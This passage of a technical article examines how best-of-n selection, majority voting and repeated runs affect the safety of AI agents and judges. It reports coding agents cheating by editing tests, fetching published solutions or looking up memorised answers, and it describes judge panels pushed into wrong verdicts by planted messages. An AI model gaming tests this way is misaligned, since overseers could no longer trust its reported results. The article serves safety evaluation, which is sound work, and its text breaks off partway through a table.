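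Even if the filter is very accurate on average, an unsafe candidate can still be selected, because the ranking step can favour the unsafe candidates that the filter wrongly passed. Pessimistic selection limits how strongly the ranking favours them but can't remove them. If 5% of the candidates that pass are unsafe, even a random choice among them is unsafe 5% of the time. The theory covers independent outputs or whole runs, and doesn't apply directly to an agent that selects at every step.

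*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in step-by-step selection, using simulated robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, a scorer simulated every candidate movement five steps ahead and gave equal weight to safety and task progress. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each, first with an accurate simulator and then with three flawed ones. One put objects in the wrong positions, and the other two had the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

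| | One candidate | 75 candidates, accurate scorer | 75 candidates, flawed scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |

With flawed scorers, selection still helped a little on average, but most of the safety gain was gone and some tasks became more dangerous. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, violations in the hardest tasks near people rose from 10% (5 of 50 runs) with 30 candidates to 18% (9 of 50) with 75. Khattar and colleagues highlighted those tasks because they showed the effect.

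Their count of missed dangers is stronger evidence. They took saved decisions made with noisy object positions and applied a rule that discarded every candidate the scorer predicted to be unsafe. The rule still picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. The scorer predicted no violation in any of these cases, so no stricter rule based on the same predictions could have caught them.

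Soft selection reduced violations for all three kinds of error. When the arm responded too strongly, for example, violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. The best degree of softness depended on the kind of error. Combining soft selection with different weights on safety and progress cut violations in the tasks near people to two runs in 50, but it made both safety and completion worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

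### Runs that the agent discards

When a chatbot writes 16 replies and shows one, the other 15 usually have no effect. But an agent that completes 16 live runs may have sent 16 sets of emails before the scorer compares the runs. If each run has a 1% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is 14.9%, the same as with the worst scorer in the table. Even a perfect scorer can't reduce this risk, because scoring happens after the actions have been taken.

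The step-by-step method of Bhandari and colleagues avoids this problem because commands that the selector rejects never run. They also point out that comparing whole runs is often impractical for an agent on a person's own computer, because there is only one machine. However, choosing before execution requires the selector to predict what each command will do.

A system can try candidate actions in copies of the environment and observe their effects before acting on the main machine. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a setup that restores a separate virtual machine for each candidate and lets each branch run for several steps. A judge compares the results, and the software carries out only the first action of the winning branch on the main machine. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that returns to a saved state within milliseconds, whereas rebuilding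 the state by repeating earlier actions took about 14 seconds.

If the copied machine still has internet access and working passwords, its actions can reach real people and accounts, and restoring the disk does not recall an email or cancel a bank transfer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by trial and error, requires agents to explore only in sandboxes, against simulated services or in a dry-run mode. On live systems, it calls for limits on scope and rate, plus human confirmation of risky actions. The same rule makes sense for candidate runs that the agent will discard.

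### What selection did in coding agents

Bhandari and colleagues tested most directly whether selection by a judge makes coding agents cheat, using 89 terminal tasks, two generating models and two selecting models. Selection raised the weaker generator's pass rate from 47.5% to 55.2% with eight candidates, and the stronger generator's from 73.3% to 76.7%. A judge model examined all 2,300 passing attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or fetching the published solution. It found cheating in 0.9% of passing attempts without selection and 0.7% with it.

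This suggests that selection doesn't cause a large increase, but only four of the 17 cases came from runs without selection, too few to rule out that selection doubles the rate. Other safety-related measures were mixed. On 36 harder tasks, the share of runs with risky, unapproved actions fell with selection from 10% to 3% for the weaker generator and rose from 3% to 4% for the stronger one. Neither change was statistically significant. Runs with selection also took 40% to 50% fewer turns, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake.

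Selection can cause harm. In one run on an ambiguous task, the selecting model picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. In later turns it kept picking commands that downloaded the repository and read the solution, even though the researchers had asked it to favour genuine progress. This happened in one of the 1,870 passing attempts that used selection.

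Selection by tests has a less reassuring record, although the failures are mostly broken software rather than dangerous actions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then used hidden tests to check whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones under each of three search strategies. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

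One of the three strategies improves a single program repeatedly and keeps the version with the best visible score. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap between visible and hidden test scores with this strategy. OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with a tree search that expands the highest-scoring version. More search steps did not reliably close the gap for any agent. These strategies resemble best-of-n, but they build on earlier attempts instead of drawing independent candidates.

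A scorer built for security can reduce risk. *SecCodePRM* (2026) found that about 75% of working programs were secure when candidates were chosen at random. Choosing the candidate ranked highest by a model trained to detect security flaws clearly raised that share, and worked better than using a general-purpose scorer.

Selecting on a score that ignores safety doesn't always increase cheating either. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote an agent's software and kept the versions that scored better. Cheating on a separate set of programming tasks declined over successive versions. This is weak evidence about choosing among a single agent's outputs, because the process selected among agent designs and the study doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline.

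### Checking a scorer before use

A scorer can match human reviewers' judgments on 99% of ordinary outputs and still be wrong about the few that get selected. The following checks focus on those selected outputs and on the ways an agent can influence its own score.

1. Label the winners. Run the full selection process at the deployed n and have people check the candidates it picks. Random candidates mostly come from the range where the scorer is reliable.
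2. Vary n using one saved pool. Khattar and colleagues saved 75 candidates per decision and applied their rule to the first five, then to larger groups. If the share of unsafe winners grows with n, use fewer candidates or softer selection. For an agent that selects at every step, confirm the result in complete runs, because each choice changes the later candidates.
3. Add known cases. Put an unsafe shortcut that finishes the task quickly among safe candidates and see where it ranks. Also include a candidate that stops to ask for permission, which a scorer based on progress may put last.
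4. Test the tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes choosing the program that passes the most model-written tests, and notes that this works only if the tests are sound and separate good programs from bad ones. A correct reference program should pass all of them and deliberately broken ones should fail. Keep a second set of tests hidden from both the agent and the scorer, as Zhao and colleagues did.
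5. Keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. Tampering never raised a score in *OWE-Bench*, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code and tests.
6. Include a test that no honest candidate can pass. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), such a test exposed agents that had read saved answers. They scored 100% on a contract-analysis task, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox.
7. If the scorer is a language model, repeat its judgements and shuffle the order of the candidates. A winner that changes with the order is a sign that the scores don't separate the candidates.
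8. Decide what happens when every candidate fails. *SynthFix* returns the greedy candidate anyway, which is tolerable for a patch that a developer will review. The safety-first rule that Khattar and colleagues tested selects no action, and an agent that can delete files or send money should likewise stop and ask.

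## Choosing by majority vote

Self-consistency voting samples several answers and uses the most common one, so an agent makes its usual choice more often. This reduces unsafe choices if the agent usually chooses safely, but increases them if its usual choice is unsafe.

### From school mathematics to agents and judges

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the method for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. The model samples m lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer a_i. The software ignores the reasoning and returns the answer a with the highest count:

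count(a) = number of samples i with a_i = a

Taking the majority answer from 40 samples of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, raised accuracy on school mathematics questions from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that output gave 74.1%, so an unweighted count was enough. Wang and colleagues warned that the method works only when answers come from a fixed set or when someone can define what it means for two open-ended outputs to agree.

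Some agents now choose individual steps by vote. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), Lee, Erdogan and colleagues had a web agent propose up to 20 candidates for its next action, such as a click or typed text, and carry out the most common one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a variant that keeps sampling until one action leads by a set number of votes. Developers also use votes to make judge models' verdicts more consistent. *HybridResearcher* (2026) trains a research agent using five judge votes per answer. A single verdict differed from the consensus in 8.2% of cases.

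### What five votes do to an unsafe choice

Suppose each sample takes an unsafe action with probability p and otherwise refuses. With k independent samples, where k is odd, the unsafe action wins with probability

sum from j = (k+1)/2 to k of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j samples out of k. With five samples, an unsafe action that the agent takes 5% of the time wins about 0.1% of votes. One that it takes 30% of the time wins 16%, and one that it takes 70% of the time wins 84%. More votes push the results further apart: with 15 samples, 30% becomes 5% and 70% becomes 95%.

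Real agents' violation rates span much of this range. In the insider-trading test by Libert and colleagues, Qwen3 235B made the illegal trade about 30% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, so a majority vote over five independent samples would roughly halve its violations. Mistral Small made the trade in 59% to 76% of samples, depending on the temperature, and the same vote would raise those rates to between 67% and 91%.

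Voting can also give a different result from greedy decoding, although both favour likely outputs. In the earlier example of an agent with three ways to start its reasoning, greedy decoding never led to a trade, but 60% of samples at a temperature of 1 did. A majority vote over five samples at that temperature would lead to a trade 68% of the time.

### Samples that share mistakes

The formula uses the unsafe rate for a single task, but a tester usually knows only the average over many tasks. If an agent takes an unsafe action 5% of the time on every task, five votes cut the rate to 0.1%. If it instead takes the action 70% of the time on one task in 14 and never on the others, the average is still 5%, but five votes raise it to 6%.

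Researchers describe this pattern as correlation between errors: if one sample goes wrong on a task, the others probably will too. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes k correlated ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two samples' errors. With ρ at 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more samples can never raise this above 3.3. Giving each sample a different reasoning strategy should have made the errors less alike, but it did not improve the results.

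Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 65.7% of them. A safety team that checked only an agent's average violation rate could similarly miss that voting had made violations more likely on most tasks.

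Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten model-benchmark comparisons. Reasoning also made mistakes rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit from voting changed little. But because a reasoning agent's wrong samples are more likely to match, their agreement gives a safety assessor weaker evidence that the answer is right.

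Using several different models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Deciding which votes count as the same

The binomial calculation assumes two options. With more than two, an option can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, presents this as a strength, since a correct answer that appears only 30% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are all different. An unsafe action can win the same way. If it appears 30% of the time and no two safe responses match, it wins whenever at least two of the five samples choose it. That happens 47% of the time, compared with 16% when the only options are acting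 and refusing.

An agent's safe responses often differ in wording, while tool calls have a fixed format and are easy to match. Suppose an agent is sampled five times on an instruction to clean up a server. It declines once, asks for approval once, says once that it must check the backups first, and twice produces the same command to delete a folder.

| Grouping rule | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
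| Match the exact text | Delete 2; three other responses, 1 each | Agent deletes the folder |
| Count only tool calls | Delete 2 | Agent deletes the folder |
| Group by whether the folder is deleted now | Don't delete 3; delete 2 | Agent leaves the folder alone |

Bahuguna dropped samples with no extractable answer before counting votes. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but it is an easy mistake to make with an agent. A refusal in plain words contains no tool call, so the same rule would discard it, and a single vote to delete could then win over four refusals.

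The result of a majority vote can also depend on how partial answers are counted. In an example from Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*, a request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers in 20 samples. A three-way vote returns a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, refusal wins 12 to 8, and if they count as compliance, compliance wins 17 to 3.

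Many systems use another language model to group answers. The prompt in *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, instructs the model to treat "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as a match, but not "Paris" and "London". Actions are harder to compare. "Delete the folder" and "back up the folder, then delete it" have the same goal but very different risks, and two calls to the same tool can differ only in a file path. For safety decisions, a grouping rule should compare actions by their consequences rather than by their wording or the tool they use.

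Lee and colleagues tested majority voting, using a model to merge actions with the same meaning. On 165 tasks on test websites, ten votes per step raised the agent's success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%. On 300 tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20. They think this probably happened because similar actions in different words still split the vote. The real-website results come from a single run at each setting, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

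The software must also turn the winning group into one output. In *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running agent workflows, accuracy on tool tasks was 71.4% when a judge model selected an existing sample and 39.7% when it wrote a new response based on all the samples. A new response might also contain an action that no sample proposed.

### Majority, unanimity and a single objection

An operator who worries more about unsafe actions than about delays can use a stricter rule. Under a unanimity rule, the agent acts only if every sample chooses the same action. Under a single-objection rule, the agent stops if any sample refuses or asks for approval, and otherwise takes the most common action. When each sample can only act or refuse, the two rules give the same result.

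The table shows those results for five independent samples. The rate is how often one sample would take an unsafe action (second and third columns) or refuse a harmless request (last two columns).

| Rate per sample | Unsafe action goes ahead, majority | Unsafe action goes ahead, unanimity or single objection | Needless refusal, majority | Needless refusal, unanimity or single objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
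| 5% | 0.1% | 0.00003% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% | 16% | 83% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% | 84% | 99.8% |

The stricter rules help a great deal even when the agent usually chooses the unsafe action, but they also make it stop often during harmless work. If each sample needlessly objects 5% of the time, the agent stops at 23% of harmless steps and would finish only about one in 170 harmless 20-step runs without stopping. This is a good reason to reserve the stricter rules for the few steps that can do serious damage, such as payments and deletions.

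Shared mistakes also make a unanimity requirement less effective. In the example where an agent goes wrong 70% of the time on one task in 14, requiring five matching votes cuts the average violation rate from 5% to 1.2%, whereas a majority vote raises it. If mistakes were independent, the rate under unanimity would be about 0.00003%.

The two strict rules differ when several actions are possible. Suppose 60% of samples choose one harmless action, 35% choose another and 5% object. The unanimity rule stops the agent 92% of the time, while the single-objection rule stops it 23% of the time. However, the single-objection rule works only if a sample objects. If 30% of samples choose an unsafe action and the rest choose a safe one without objecting, the rule never stops the agent, and the agent takes the unsafe action 16% of the time, the same as under majority vote.

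*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes another method that can also abstain. The method draws an output from one of several models and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. It is likely to reject an output that has a high probability under one model and a very low probability under the others. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it abstains. It does not need to group outputs by meaning, but it requires probabilities that customers can no longer get from models such as GPT-6.2.

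### Experiments on safety and on agents

No published experiment appears to compare an agent's violation rate with and without voting. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions but did not test it in a deployed system.

The closest experiments on safety use multiple-choice questions. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of safety questions based on law, voting improved the average accuracy of 18 of 20 models. Accuracy barely changed for models whose answers varied little from sample to sample.

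Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured harm more directly by having radiologists label which wrong answers to 200 questions could injure a patient. They compared greedy decoding with a majority vote of up to 20 samples in eight models. Without reference material, voting reduced high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%, and the rate of answers that directly supported an unsafe decision stayed at 1.1%. Voting changed little because the models' samples usually agreed. Giving models clinician-written evidence that supported the correct answer had a much larger effect, cutting high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6% in a larger group of 34 models, though such evidence would not be available in practice.

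In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents that used search tools to answer questions. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions and simulated votes among the runs.

| Model | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
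| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting added at most two points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that send several runs to the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the models, but left roughly 40% to 45% of questions unanswered. It hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, so an operator can't assume it will work for a given model. These agents could only search, read and answer, but voting over whole runs that send emails or move money would have the same side effects as best-of-n.

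Operators can also use disagreement among votes to decide when to step in. Lee and colleagues found that votes were more divided in failed runs than in successful ones, especially at important steps. When the vote was split, they called the same model again to choose among the proposed actions. In a system that can do harm, a split vote could trigger a request for human approval instead.

### Panels of safety judges

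A panel of judge models can vote on whether an action is safe, but its members often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for correlated votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found somewhat less overlap in the mistakes of another panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

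Panels of models can still reduce errors. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models to label content as safe or unsafe. Judging alone, the average model wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items. A majority vote cut this to 21.6%, but it would have cut it to 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent.

The benefit disappeared when all six judges first read a message in which six invented colleagues called the item unsafe, and the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless cases. Messages pushing the judges towards "unsafe" changed their verdicts 75% of the time, compared with 17% for messages pushing towards "safe". The main danger for these models was needless blocking, although one of the six readily followed both kinds of message. Judges should vote before they see each other's opinions or a summary that contains a verdict. Five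 samples from one agent have the same weakness, because a malicious web page in their shared input can mislead all of them.

Some evidence suggests that judges' errors overlap less in other settings. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines cases where a judge changes its verdict after a rewording that should make no difference. For every pair of judges, the overlap between the items whose verdicts flipped was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A majority vote could reduce such flips, but this is calculated from individual judges' results and was not tested with a panel.

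The voting rule can change the result for judges as well as agents. In one set of privacy policies examined in *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges confirmed 32 contradictions by majority vote but only 12 unanimously. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), Ullah and Serwadda accepted database queries only if every judge approved, and did not test a majority rule. Larger panels let through fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, and the results depended on which judges were on the panel.

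A majority can also overrule the one judge that is right. In an example from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking, one judge noticed a qualification that made the evidence conflicting, and the other two outvoted it. A separate check with a veto caught the mistake, but in another case it blocked a correct verdict over a minor detail.

Majority voting also needs a rule for missing votes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses three judges to label replies. If two of the votes are unreadable, the one valid vote becomes the majority label, and the largest judge's vote decides ties. An assessor who sees only the final label can't tell a single valid vote from three judges agreeing, so the log should keep every vote.

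## Consistency between runs and the search for rare failures

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, even at temperature 0. Estimating how often an agent fails therefore takes many runs, and for failures rarer than about one in a thousand, simply repeating the task takes a lot of compute. Researchers have tried to reduce this by searching directly for unsafe runs or by extrapolating from smaller tests.

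### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding would always produce the same text if the model's scores were always the same, but computers round the numbers they add. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so the order of addition affects their last digits.

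*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes differences between runs to changes in batch size, the number of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a graphics processor that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time.

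To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Rounding can change the choice only when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, but a long reply has many tokens where that can happen.

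*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also significantly change greedy outputs. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Providers also change their serving software. The faults at Anthropic in 2025 began and ended on different dates for different models. According to InfoQ (2025), one of them affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and another affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days in August. A tester who completes every run in one afternoon can't detect this variation, so it is better to spread the runs over several days. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

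### The fix and its uptake

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The change also slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to generate 1,000 short replies rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

Developers of the main open-source engines adopted the idea within a year. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the company's work, for SGLang, an engine that competes with vLLM. DeepSeek uses batch-invariant operations in training DeepSeek-V4. vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode, which its *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta feature. Operators have to turn the mode on when they start the server, which a customer of a hosted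 model can't do.

These modes don't cover everything that varies on a server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether token scores stayed bit-for-bit identical when the server split a long prompt into different chunks or reused stored work from an earlier request. Both are common with agents, which resend a growing conversation at every step. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, the modes in both engines failed some comparisons in every category. vLLM's list of verified models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so an operator should check that list before relying on the mode. A mismatch in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, but it could still change the run.

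Speed has been the main reason to leave these modes off. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system, which fixes in advance which fast routines the engine uses, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They also found that under greedy decoding with SGLang's standard settings, varying only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

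### How one token changes a run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. They used three models, two agent programs and two temperatures per model, and ran every task ten times in each combination, for 60,000 runs in total.

In one task, an agent using Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then diverged. The first run planned to search for the relevant class. It searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, then inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run planned to look through the source code. It searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and completed the task.

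Temperature 0 delayed such splits but didn't prevent them. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 at temperature 1 to 56 at temperature 0. Whole-benchmark scores showed no sign of the added stability that people expect from temperature 0. Their standard deviation between runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points across all configurations, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.7 to 1.2 with one agent program when the temperature was lowered to 0. An estimate from ten runs is too rough to prove that temperature 0 made the scores less stable.

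Other systems vary less. *MemCode* (2026), a study of long-term memory for agents, repeated a 1,540-question test six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. The best and worst totals differed by only 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. As with refusals, though, individual answers can change even when the total is stable.

### Requiring success on every attempt

Two measures make the variation within tasks visible. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

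pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester then averages each measure over all tasks. An agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs has a pass@3 of 100%, since any three runs include a success, but a pass^3 of only 47%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits Yao and colleagues with introducing pass^k.

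With one of the agent programs that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt at a temperature of 1. In a typical set of five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so about 37% would have mixed results. The overall score nevertheless had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found a similar gap with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 planning and optimisation tasks, of which the agent solved 47 at least once in three runs but only 14 every time.

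Stronger models can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of software failures, running each agent three times with a weaker model, Luna, and three times with a stronger one, Sol. With Sol, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. One agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs with Luna, so a comparison based on one run could easily have ranked it wrongly. Earlier research cited in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* found that more capable models aren't always this much more reliable.

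For safety, the natural version of pass^k counts a run as a success if the agent takes no prohibited action. The value of k should reflect how often the task recurs. If an agent runs a backup every night, with a 0.1% chance each night of deleting something it shouldn't, it has a 69% chance of getting through a year without an accident. Pass@k is useful for judging capability and for settings where someone checks the results, but it is the wrong measure for actions that can't be undone, because a later success does not restore a deleted file.

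An assessor can also compare the steps the agent took in each run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks. In the conditions where repeated runs used similar sequences of tools, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequences varied more. Tool sequences are easy to log and can be compared without knowing the correct answers, so variation in them could serve as a warning sign in a live system.

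The same study calls variation in tool-call arguments benign because it did not correlate significantly with correctness. Such variation may still matter for safety, since a wrong path caused the deletion of the home directory.

### Why a lower temperature is not a steadier test

A tester who lowers the temperature to get repeatable scores is testing a different agent from the one people will use. The effect on scores varies between models and is hard to predict. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with one agent program, and its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other. Devstral-2, a larger coding model, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

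The danger is greater in a safety test because a lower temperature can hide violations, as it did for DeepSeek V3.1 in the insider-trading scenario.

More runs at the deployed temperature give a steadier score without this problem. If single runs of a benchmark have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the average of nine has one of 0.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. (These figures assume an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level.)

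An operator who needs to replay a particular run can record its random seed and turn on a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's example does this at a temperature of 0.7. Replaying the run can help explain why it failed, but it is still a single sample, so repeating it a hundred times gives no more information about the failure rate.

### The arithmetic of exposure

If an agent has a probability p of failing at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is

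1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a run is 2% over 20 steps, 18% over 200 and 86% over 2,000. If failures cluster in the same few runs, the share of 200-step runs with a failure could be as low as 0.1%. If no run fails twice, it could be as high as 20%. The average in every case is one failure per 1,000 steps.

A test with no failures can only put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate, and the same formula gives that limit. An agent with a failure rate of p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n.

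| Runs with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A test of 300 runs with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 failures in a million runs. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If deployed runs are five times as long as the test runs and the risk per step is the same, the upper limit after a test with no failures rises from 1% to about 5% per run.

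These limits also assume that the test runs are a random sample of what the agent will do. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in 50 and never on the others. A test of 30 tasks with ten runs each has a 55% chance of missing the problem, while a test of 300 different tasks has a 0.2% chance. Repeating a task only measures the randomness of decoding, so for a fixed budget, adding tasks to cover more situations usually gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate. Dangerous tasks still need enough repeats to show whether the agent is consistent.

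### How BOA searches for unsafe runs

Random sampling spends most of its effort on runs that the agent is likely to produce anyway. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose a search method called BOA, which looks for unsafe runs among the less likely ones. It works as follows:

1. The tester supplies the model, the deployed decoding settings, a task prompt, an environment that executes tool calls, a judge that labels runs as safe or unsafe, and a likelihood budget ε (a small number that determines how unlikely a run may be).
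2. BOA sets a threshold for each length. Every long text has a tiny probability, so a fixed cutoff would exclude all long runs. For a run of n tokens, the threshold is τ(n) = ε × L_n, where L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens in runs sampled at the deployed settings.
3. Within each turn, BOA builds a tree of possible outputs, adding four tokens at a time and trying up to ten continuations at each point. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that seem most likely to become unsafe.
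4. When a branch ends in a valid tool call, the environment executes it and returns the result. BOA then starts a new tree for the next turn. It continues from a sample of the completed turns and drops those whose probability is below the budget.
5. The judge scores the finished runs. If time runs out on a branch, BOA samples several ways to continue it and averages their scores. Each point in the tree gets the average score of its branches, weighted by their probability.

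The result is the safety score, defined as

S = total probability of safe runs within the budget / total probability of all runs within the budget

For example, suppose three runs are within the budget, with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and only the last is unsafe. The safety score is 45/50, or 0.9. The other half of the probability belongs to runs below the threshold, which don't count.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents. They gave BOA up to ten minutes per prompt and compared it with the benchmark's usual method, which labels one greedy run per prompt as safe or unsafe.

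| Model | Temperature and truncation | Tokens per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 92,900 | 358 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 6,700 | 122 seconds |
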